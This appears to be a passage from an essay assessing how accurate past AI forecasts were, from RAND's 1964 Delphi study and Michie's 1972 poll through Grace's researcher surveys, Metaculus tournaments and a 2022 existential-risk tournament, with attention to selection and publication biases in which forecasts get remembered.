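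| Automatic libraries that find and copy documents | 1974–79 | Newspaper archives went online around 1980 and large collections of journals in the mid-1990s. Journals decide the case, because RAND expected these libraries to help researchers. | Forecast too early |
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis service began in 1973. | Forecast slightly too late |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | A Canadian program translated weather bulletins from 1977, but general text had to wait until about 2016. General text decides the case. | Forecast too early |
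| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | Driverless vehicles carried passengers in Morgantown, West Virginia, from 1975. If an attendant may be on board, London had such trains in 1968. | On time |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | Computers were already scheduling production and managing stock, but nobody had defined when a calculation becomes a decision. | Undecidable |
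| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewers | 1979–90 | The first household robot to sell in large numbers was a vacuum cleaner launched in 2002. | Forecast too early |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | No machine could do this in 2000. Language models of the 2020s can answer such questions, though they may have met similar ones in training. | Forecast too early |

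Five of the forecast dates were too early, two were right, one was slightly too late, and two cannot be judged. The successes involved looking up stored text, passing on records and running vehicles on a closed track. Most of the failures required machines to understand language or cope with untidy surroundings.

The translation forecasts were among the least accurate. The science panel was even more optimistic about translation, with a median between 1971 and 1975. Two years after the study, the US government cancelled its translation projects. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) nevertheless cites automated translators among the predictions that "came true", although they arrived about four decades later than the panels expected.

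The five early forecasts and one late one do not show a heavy bias, because the panel gave each event only an even chance of happening by its median date. If the panel had judged well, about half of the events should have happened by then. Of the eight items with a clear outcome, three had, which is close to the expected four.

The panel did worse at judging how late the events might be. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels, including the one on automation, for the date by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, so an event with an even chance of happening within 15 years would have a 90% chance of happening within 27. If the ratio held for these eight items, the panel was 90% confident that each of six would happen by 1991, and the robots and the IQ machine by about 2011.

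About seven of the eight should have met those later dates, but on a strict reading only three did. A generous reading, which accepts newspaper archives as automatic libraries and vacuum cleaners as robot servants, could give five. Eight items are too few for a precise measurement, and several of the misses had a common cause. Still, the panel appears to have been more overconfident than biased towards early dates.

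The clearest case is the IQ machine, for which the automation panel's median date was 1990 and the middle half of its forecasts ran from 1984 to 2000. Across the whole study, this middle range was on average about as long as the wait until the median date, with a third of it before the median. An average range around 1990 would therefore have run from 1981 to 2007. The panel's members agreed unusually closely on a forecast that turned out to be about 30 years too early.

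Experts on other subjects made mistakes of similar size. The panels' combined forecast for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. They expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, but it was about 6.1 billion.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of 100 technical innovations, also from the 1960s, shows the same overconfidence more plainly. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to succeed before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of the cases. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), about 45% came true. The comparison is rough because many of the items were ambiguous and Kahn and Wiener did not make clear to what extent they meant the list as a forecast.

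### The poll of 1972

The RAND study contains little about human-level AI, but a poll eight years later addressed it directly. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence published answers from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he says little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

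Respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The total is 101% because of rounding.

Counting from 1972, the first group expected human-level AI by 1992 and was wrong. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so that group was also wrong unless the standard for adult human intelligence is very generous. The largest group has not been proved wrong. Most of these researchers were therefore far more cautious than the founders' famous quotations suggest.

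AI Impacts gives the median as 50 years, which would be later than in most surveys since 2005, but notes that the poll seems to have had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 30 years would have had to choose one or the other. If the true expectations of the middle group were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. If most of that group had 25 or 30 years in mind, the median would be earlier.

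The missing options may also explain an apparent contradiction in AI Impacts' account. The *Michie Survey* page describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer, but also says that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years. Both can be true only if the people who chose "20" meant somewhat longer than that.

Accounts also differ on how many people took part. Michie gives 67, while AI Impacts gives 67 on one page and 63 on another. If the percentages are simple rounded shares, neither total can produce 27, 32 and 42%, but 60 answers split into 16, 19 and 25 can. Perhaps some people left the question blank, since Michie describes another result as coming only from "those replying". Whichever total is right, the experts were widely divided.

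That other question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Separately, most respondents expected success in the field to improve human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

The poll has two larger weaknesses. Respondents seem to have given dates without probabilities, and Michie wrote that there was no objective way to predict how fast machine intelligence would develop. For the time being, he wrote, one could only record samples of opinion.

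### The Delphi study of 1973

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reported a Delphi study in which they asked AI experts about particular products. They chose the products by dividing the field into areas and imagining what progress in each might lead to. Two of the four researchers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory and two at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was built. Their paper also reprints the percentages from the 1972 poll.

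The experts gave one date for a prototype of each product and another for its commercial version. RAND had often left this distinction unclear. Its item on automated rapid transit, for example, could mean a single line or a common form of transport. With two dates, a later reader can judge whether the experts misjudged the technology or only how quickly customers would buy it.

The experts also judged whether each application was possible and desirable. But because the researchers had invented the products, the study could not show which developments the experts would have thought of first. In RAND's study, by contrast, the science panel had proposed its own inventions.

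Firschein and colleagues wrote that machines were "still remote" from an intelligence as complex as human thought. They were interested in less capable systems that might affect society much sooner.

### Why old forecasting studies are hard to learn from

In 2019 Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in long-range forecasting exercises of all kinds, with horizons of at least ten years. He concluded that little could be learned from them and gave seven reasons. Most of these reasons apply to the studies of 1964 to 1973, though not equally.

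His first reason, vague wording, is the most serious problem for RAND. Several of his examples match items from the 1964 study, such as a central data store with "wide access", which could describe a computer network with thousands of users or one with billions. Gordon and Helmer thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for exact dates for things that happen gradually.

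Muehlhauser's list includes a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988. In the RAND study, those years are the quartiles of the science panel's answers. A quarter of the panel named a date before 1972, a quarter named one after 1988, and the median was 1975. Scoring the range as a single prediction would therefore misrepresent the panel's answers.

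Another of Muehlhauser's reasons is that forecasters rarely state their confidence in numbers. This applies to the 1972 poll but much less to RAND, whose panels gave dates by which they thought an event was 50% likely to have happened, and in many cases 90% likely. He also lists the difficulty of finding reliable records, which is less of a problem for these studies too. It is easy to look up when a legal database opened, but harder to establish how many workers lost their jobs to office machines.

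None of the studies includes a baseline, so the automation panel's three successes may not have required special knowledge. A banker in 1964 might have predicted the link between shops and banks just as well.

Muehlhauser also doubts that participants in such exercises had much incentive to be accurate, because organisers rarely planned to check the forecasts. Gordon and Helmer announced no such plan. RAND's 2020 article highlights several successes, but it is a short retrospective for general readers and does not score every forecast.

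These studies cannot show whether the Delphi method made forecasts better, because they had no similar group that answered without seeing anyone else's views. Opinions did converge when the organisers repeated a question, with the gap between the quartiles typically shrinking to about five-eighths of its original size, although the automation panel's shrank only to 73%. But forecasts did not always become more accurate as they converged. Between the last two rounds, the automation panel's median for the IQ machine moved five years further from the truth while the range of answers narrowed.

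Muehlhauser's last reason is that old forecasting exercises may differ too much from the forecasts people need today. His colleagues had trained in estimating probabilities and could learn from decades of research on forecasting. Gordon and Helmer described a "near-vacuum" of tested methods for looking far ahead, so their panels had almost no such research to draw on.

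## Why remembered forecasts are a biased sample

In the 1972 poll, only about a quarter of the computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years, but most of the famous forecasts from that period give dates about that close. Selection bias could explain much of the difference, because the forecasts in a collection may differ systematically from the forecasts people held. A forecast gets onto a list only if someone believes it and publishes it, and other people quote it and still remember it after its date has passed. Optimists probably have an advantage at every step.

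### Optimists join the field

People who think a problem can be solved soon are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view as a mixture of what she knows about AI and largely unrelated factors, such as a hopeful temperament. If hopeful people enter the field more often, its members will predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. The same selection can happen again when researchers in the field decide whether to work on AGI.

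Suppose 1,000 people know the same facts about AI and on average expect it in 2060. The 100 most hopeful, whose average is 2040, become AI researchers. The other 900 must then average about 2062. Most of this 22-year gap is error in the researchers' average, which is 20 years earlier than the whole group's because researchers are the smaller and more heavily selected group.

In the MIRI dataset, forecasts by AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by about two decades, and forecasts by AI researchers and people outside the field differ by several more. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, since expertise or wishful thinking could also produce them.

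This matters more because some groups are better represented than others. Of the 41 statements made since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. Surveys of AI researchers, including the 1972 poll, don't remove this bias, because everyone who receives the questionnaire has already chosen the field.

### Who publishes a date

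Most people with an opinion about AI never publish it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons early dates appear in print more often than late ones, including the recruitment of optimists.

Another reason is that people seldom write down what everybody already believes. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't reflect public opinion. Similarly, authors who expect no thinking machines for a long time may feel they have nothing to report.

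This bias favours unusual opinions of any kind, so very late dates and claims that AI is impossible should also be more likely to be published. Taube and Dreyfus did publish such claims, but the MIRI dataset's timeline forecasts do not include them. Collecting only forecasts with dates leaves out much of this sceptical extreme.

People also worry more about events that seem close. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its effects than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print what they write. Good, for example, gave his 1959 date while describing an explosion in science.

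Sometimes late forecasts go unrecorded because the people who hold them have no reason to state them. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five will describe a world without AI and probably not discuss it. A collector would find five forecasts with an average date of about 2025, although the average for all ten writers is 2050. Reading more carefully would not correct this, because the other books contain no forecast.

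### The bet that became one prediction

Collectors can also miss forecasts that AI will arrive late, even when people stated them. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000, payable to charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell them apart.

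*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins if none does.

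The MIRI dataset counted Kurzweil as making a prediction in his bet with Kapor, but counted Kapor as making none. A collector should record both forecasts or neither, because any outcome that proves one man right proves the other wrong. Kapor predicted that something would not happen, but he made the statement they bet on. *Bet 1* (2002), the wager's page on the Long Bets website, lists Kapor as the "predictor" and Kurzweil as the "challenger". The blog post *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) likewise says that Kapor "predicted" and Kurzweil "countered".

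Kurzweil may well win the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, and by late October 2025 they gave him an 85% chance. In an experiment that did not follow the bet's rules, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

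If Kurzweil wins, a collection that leaves out Kapor's prediction will be missing a sceptic's mistake. But anyone who said in 1960 that there would be no human-level AI by 1980 was right, so a list of older forecasts without predictions of what AI would not achieve lacks the most accurate forecasts of the period.

A related error affected a group whose members were apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded each "within 70 years" as a forecast of 70 years and ignored the other answers. With this method, the recorded horizon depends almost entirely on the question. Suppose that two people in a group of ten expect AI within 20 years and seven, including those two, expect it within 70. Asking the group about 20 years would produce two forecasts of 20 years, while asking about 70 would produce seven forecasts of 70. AI Impacts says it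 has tried to minimise such errors in its edited version.

### From a poll to a list of quotations

People who write about the history of AI quote only a few of the published forecasts, and a date that is close or has already been missed makes a better story than a distant one. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly this affects which forecasts get quoted. The table below illustrates how much it could matter, using the real shares of respondents from the 1972 poll and invented chances of quotation.

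| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Invented chance of later quotation | Quotations per 1,000 respondents | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 years | 27% | 20% | 54 | 84% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2% | 6.4 | 10% |
| More than 50 years | 42% | 1% | 4.2 | 7% |

Even if every quotation on this list were accurate and in context, a reader would conclude that five out of six computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years, when only about one in four did.

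The result depends on how the chances of being quoted compare with each other, not on how high they are. If writers quoted every kind of forecast a tenth as often, the list would be shorter but have the same proportions. If a short forecast were only five times as likely to be quoted as any other, 65% of the list would be short forecasts. If it were twice as likely, 42% would be.

Such a list can also look unanimous by chance. That may be why the six forecasts from before 1980 in the edited MIRI dataset all have short horizons. Six forecasts drawn at random from the invented list would all be under 20 years about one time in three (0.84⁶ ≈ 0.35), compared with about one time in 2,600 for six drawn from the respondents.

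The original dataset gave the poll very little weight. By Grace's count in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), 63 people answered the poll, while the dataset contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The dataset included the poll as a single entry, and then apparently again by accident, because the collectors mistook the copy of its results in Firschein's paper for another survey. Grace argues that if other forecasters of the time disagreed with the people polled, those other forecasters were the outliers. She concludes that researchers did not simply keep predicting "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth.

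### What expired forecasts can show

A forecast can become famous as a failure only after its date has passed, and short-range forecasts reach their dates first. By 1967, critics could mock the ten-year predictions Simon had made in 1957. If somebody at the same meeting had predicted human-level AI within a hundred years, nobody could call that forecast a failure before 2057.

Armstrong and Sotala found 15 forecasts in their data whose predicted dates had already passed. They graphed the time between each failed forecast and its predicted date, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to their graphs of expert and non-expert forecasts. They concluded that recent forecasts could well have the same biases and errors as the old ones.

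AI Impacts rejects this argument with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three forecasters predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

| Year of forecast | Dates named | Horizons that have expired |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, 2000, 2010 | 10, 20 and 30 years |
| 1990 | 2000, 2010, 2020 | 10 and 20 years |
| 2000 | 2010, 2020, 2030 | 10 years |

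The six expired forecasts have an average horizon of 16.7 years, while the average for all nine is 20. Half of the expired forecasts are ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of the full set. Forecasters behaved the same way in all three years, so the expired forecasts are shorter only because the longer ones from 1990 and 2000 have not come due.

So if forecasters had always chosen their horizons in the same way, Armstrong and Sotala should have found shorter horizons among the failed forecasts than among the rest. If the two sets really match, recent forecasters must be naming fewer distant dates than earlier ones did.

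Suppose that, in the imaginary case, a new group makes its forecasts in 2010. For the full set to then have the same proportions as the expired one, the group would need to make at least nine forecasts. If it made exactly nine, six would have to be for 10 years, three for 20 and none for 30, an average of 13.3 years. The new forecasters would differ from the old only in expecting AI sooner. That is not very reassuring, although AI Impacts remarks that a difference between old and new forecasts would seem to be good news if the old ones were bad.

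Direct comparisons do not show such a change. Forecasts made before and after 2000 have similar horizons, and the few made before 1980 have shorter horizons than later ones, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. Fifteen forecasts compared by eye may be too few to reveal a difference as small as the one in the imaginary case, where the averages are only about three years apart.

The problem disappears when the gaps between groups of forecasts are much longer than the forecasts' horizons. If the imaginary groups had made their forecasts a century apart, all the earlier groups' predicted dates would have passed before the latest group began. But in the MIRI dataset, the typical horizon and the typical gap between forecasts are both around 20 years. A fairer test would take everybody who made a forecast in the same year and wait until all their dates had passed. In the example,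 all the 1980 group's dates have passed, and its failed forecasts had an average horizon of exactly 20 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's warning may still be right, because a direct comparison of earlier and later forecasts supports it better. AI Impacts argues that if the methods used before 2000 were unsuccessful, the similarity of later forecasts to earlier ones is "some mark against current methods", though a limited one.

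### Public statements compared with surveys

The publication biases should be weaker in surveys. Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, so people may respond even if they have no surprising claim to make or cause to promote. They usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and their answers are usually anonymous. The organisers can also count the people who say AI will not arrive by a given date.

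But a survey can miss sceptics too. Dreyfus refused to answer one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, calling it a "biased questionnaire" and a waste of time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), their account of the survey, reports that they tried to find out what other non-respondents thought by choosing 28 at random and pressing them by email to reply. Only three did. One gave dates earlier than their group's average but later than its median, and the other two gave dates earlier than both. These replies don't suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but 25 of the 28 didn't answer, and somebody with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would probably have been among them.

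AI Impacts estimated the size of the publication biases by comparing surveys with public statements from similar groups. In Kruel's interviews, the median date given by AI researchers was 11 years later than the median from AI researchers who had made public statements, while the median for AGI researchers was 2 years earlier than that of their matching group. The median was 7 years later in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, and 23 years later in a survey by William Bainbridge, mostly of people outside these fields. Three more surveys had participants too mixed to compare with a single group, and their medians fell within the range for the matching groups.

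The four differences average just under ten years. AI Impacts describes the gap as "less than a decade" in one place and "roughly a decade" in another, and says it made no effort to control for most variables.

The largest difference is also the least reliable. AI Impacts found that the Bainbridge survey's median of 2085 was 23 years later than the 2062 date for statements by "others", a group with very few members. But the same page gives 2101 as the median for "others" since 2000, which would make the survey's median 16 years earlier than the statements'. Without this survey, the average difference falls to about five years.

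Other flaws could make a real gap look smaller. Kruel's interviews are in both datasets, so AI Impacts was partly comparing them with themselves. The date recorded for a public statement is also sometimes only the year under discussion, which makes public statements look later than their authors' real expectations.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that surveys gave later dates than public statements did, but AI Impacts considers their comparison weak. Their survey results all came from 1973, when Michie published his poll, while most of the public statements they used came from recent decades. Comparing surveys and statements from the same period would give a larger gap, because the early statements predicted AI especially soon.

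### The founders' dates

Correcting for a bias of about a decade would move Simon's forecast from 1980 to 1990 and Good's from 1978 to 1988, and both would still be wrong. The correction also applies to the median of a group, not to individual forecasts. Selection can make a list a poor guide to what most researchers thought, but it does not change what Simon, Good and Minsky published under their own names.

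An outsider who wanted the best-informed opinion in 1965, such as a government official, might well have asked one of them and heard a date that turned out to be much too early. Even if most of their colleagues were more cautious, that is relevant to how far to trust the field's leaders today.

The leaders are also a selected group, since Shannon was as eminent as any of them and did not share their expectations. Several leading researchers can fairly be called badly overconfident, but it is unknown whether their colleagues agreed with them in 1957 or 1967, because nobody seems to have surveyed the field on this question before 1972. By then researchers had seen fifteen years of slow progress since Simon's talk, and some may have changed their minds. Grace accepts that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days.

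### Lists of failed sceptics and of successes

A collector can use the same methods to make doubters look foolish. Armstrong and Sotala open one section of their paper with "There will never be a bigger plane built", a remark they attribute to an unnamed Boeing engineer talking about an airliner for ten people. A collector could easily compile a similar list for AI, including Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem and Dreyfus's claim that digital computers could never handle the tasks of ordinary life, but leaving out Shannon's caution and the RAND science panel's correct reverse prediction about computers. Readers would conclude that people who doubt AI are always wrong, although collections of predictions from the same years usually lead them to the opposite conclusion.

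Including predictions by critics of AI helps, but doesn't remove the bias. Armstrong and colleagues studied five predictions in detail, two of them by critics, Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle. But they chose famous cases, and a prediction may have become famous because it was extreme or because of how it turned out.

Forecasters can also get onto a list because they were right. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists and came away worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting them from helping the world's poorest people. Eleven years later he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been obviously wrong and now trusted that community's forecasts much more.

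Part of his evidence is the careers of people he met there, such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. The people who later became prominent are presumably the easiest to recall, so their success is weak evidence of how well the whole group judged the future.

He also cites dated forecasts, which are better evidence. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion, which makes the projection 20 to 26% too low, but much closer than a forecast that the boom would end. Matthews also mentions a counter-example, the Extropians, futurists whose circle produced many forecasts in the MIRI dataset. He describes their record as a case of such speculation "going badly wrong".

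Collections of forecasts for the same year can give opposite impressions. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made forecasts for 2025. Matthews praises these as very accurate and says their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. The blog post *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates twelve other forecasts about 2025. Nine predicted too much, including a claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Of the other three, one predicted too little, one was partly right, and one, by the sceptic Gary Marcus, was correct.

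The post calls its set of forecasts a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make notable near-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive near-term progress. Some of its verdicts are also too simple. For example, it marks one forecast as "False" even though that forecast gave the event only a 60% chance.

### Recording forecasts in advance

Nobody can choose a forecast for its outcome before the outcome is known. *2025 in AI predictions* is therefore more useful where it lists new forecasts for 2026 to 2050, which can be checked later. They include forecasts that something is unlikely to happen. One contributor, Guive Assadi, gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. He said he was stating this to get the credit or the blame. Without such a record, a collector looking back from 2030 would have little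 reason to notice someone who had thought mass unemployment unlikely.

The Long Bets site, which holds the wager between Kapor and Kurzweil, began in 2002 as a public register of this kind. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, the editor who later named the Maes-Garreau law, set it up to preserve the terms of each bet until it was settled. Wired complained at the time that people tend to remember only the few correct predictions, because their authors want the credit. Critics of AI have tended to remember the failures instead, and a permanent record helps correct for both habits.

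Long Bets does not correct the earlier filters. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that a predictor pays a $50 fee, each side stakes at least $200, and the odds must be even. People with mild opinions have little reason to pay. Even odds also conceal how confident each side is, since the same terms would suit someone 55% sure and someone 99% sure. Gwern adds that the site never really caught on, partly because it was effectively unusable for several years.

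For past forecasts, the best substitute is to choose the forecasters by a stated rule before examining their results. The blog Cold Takes describes a project with the research firm Arb Research in which the organisers selected a few past futurists, partly because they had predicted things comparable to advances in AI, and then assessed the futurists' records. Such a rule prevents a compiler from picking only the hits or the misses, although the project still began with prominent people.

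A forecasting tournament can deal with more of the filters at once, because the organisers write the questions and collect probabilities before the outcomes are known. Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts in this way, as *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes. People who find the subject silly may still be missing, since participants choose whether to take part, but the tournament records the forecasts of those who give an event a 5% chance as well as those who give it 95%.

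## Short-range forecasts scored since 2016

Since 2016, several organisations have collected AI forecasts before the outcomes were known and scored them later. Most had horizons of one to ten years. The forecasts concerned single abilities or test scores, so they can't show directly whether anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

### Milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys

In 2016 Grace surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They estimated the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of achieving each of 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel.

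In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened, with the help of three judges. He counted six milestones that machines reached earlier than expected and six that came late or were overdue. He judged that a machine first wrote an essay for a high-school history class in 2023, the year the researchers had expected. Machines missed only one milestone that the researchers had been 90% sure of, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

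Alexander's count does not quite match his own table, in which eight milestones look late, three of them by a year or less. He also lists two milestones, transcribing speech in many accents and building a three-dimensional model from a video, as early successes in that table but as unachieved in his later tables.

Counting early and late results is biased toward early ones. A milestone that the researchers expected in 2026 could enter a 2023 count only if it came early, because it could not yet be late. It is fairer to compare how many milestones were expected by a given year with how many were reached. The researchers expected 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023, and according to Alexander's tables, machines had reached either 9 or 11 by then. The overall pace was therefore about what the researchers expected.

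They did much worse at predicting which milestones machines would reach first. Machines had reached only five of the 11 that they expected by 2023, and picking 11 at random would have given three or four. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than expected, and language and programming faster. For example, the researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could when Alexander checked. A machine could write simple sorting programs in 2021, though they had not expected this until 2026.

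Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and received about 740 replies, only 45 of them from people who had answered before. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median date and none that came on time or late. The absence of late ones means little, because he was writing about a year after the survey and the earliest median date was 2024. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

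Three of the nine had already happened when Grace sent out the questions. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which a program had managed in 2019 and which the researchers now expected in 2027. Grace had left these items in so that the two lists would match. Respondents may have assumed that, if something had already been achieved, they were being asked about a harder version. That explanation does not apply to five other milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median estimates for those five were between four and ten years.

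Alexander suspects that respondents did so much worse in 2022 because many of them turn a feeling about difficulty into a customary number of years. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. If an event comes in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will be off by one year in the 2016 survey and by five in the 2022 survey. The forecasts partly fit this pattern, since the predicted date of the typical milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If Alexander is right, the good result of 2016 was partly luck.

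But the respondents had taken some account of the news. They moved their forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal from 2066 to 2037, and for when it would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027. If they had simply kept saying "fifty years", both dates would have moved later.

### Test scores and other measures, 2019 to 2023

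Scoring a machine on a benchmark takes much less judgment than deciding whether it folds laundry well, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best benchmark scores any system would achieve by June 2022. Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters, meaning people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments.

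One of the tests, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from examinations in many subjects, and random guessing earns about 25%. The best system had scored 44%. The forecasters expected 57%, and the result was 68%. The other test, MATH, uses problems from contests for the best American high-school students. The best system had scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

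Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the test, had said that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models.

In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for July 2023, assigning probabilities to a range of scores. The MATH result was slightly below his median estimate, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it, at the 66th. Two results are a small sample, but this is the sort of correction a forecaster can make after seeing a big miss within a year.

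Forecasts on Metaculus covered a wider range of subjects. Prieto examined a tournament of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The tournament offered cash prizes, and its questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers. Prieto scored the site's combined forecast at the time each question closed. This forecast merges the predictions of everyone who answered.

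Most of the questions asked for a number, such as a test score or a company's value, so participants spread their probability over a range. The score Prieto used is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value, and zero when it spreads the probability evenly over the whole range. The combined forecast averaged 0.70 and beat the even spread on about 70% of the questions. The average for all questions of this type on Metaculus, across all subjects, was 2.17. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead.

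Prieto checked for bias by noting where each true value fell in the forecast range. If forecasters are unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the range, another tenth in the next, and so on. The combined results fitted that pattern. But when he separated the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers, and that these errors had partly cancelled out. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also a little too high, but chance could explain the difference.

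Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI. One set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months depends heavily on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or very soon after.

Other analyses of Metaculus gave similar results. One from July 2021, which Prieto summarises, covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards predicting faster progress. In early 2023 Metaculus reviewed 152 resolved AI questions and reported that its forecasts clearly beat chance but were worse than its average for all subjects. An earlier tournament on the site, begun in late 2019 with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety researchers, had a better average score of 1.77 on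 11 numerical questions and showed no sign of bias.

Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who analyzed 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo measured how far the site's forecasts beat a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. The advantage was 0.88 for AI and 1.25 for all questions. Alexander calls the AI advantage about half the usual size, but 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. Either AI is harder to forecast than elections and wars, or Metaculus's questions about it are harder.

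### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compared AI experts with skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist Philip Tetlock made superforecasters famous, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, because it wanted to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds.

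By mid-2025, about three years after the participants answered, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with long passages.

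| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025. Before averaging, it adds (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 to the superforecasters' Brier score and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 to the experts', where 1 is the worst possible figure. The two figures are close even though the experts had thought gold almost four times as likely. When the event happens, the Brier score barely separates a 2% forecast from a 9% one, because both are nearly as wrong as possible.

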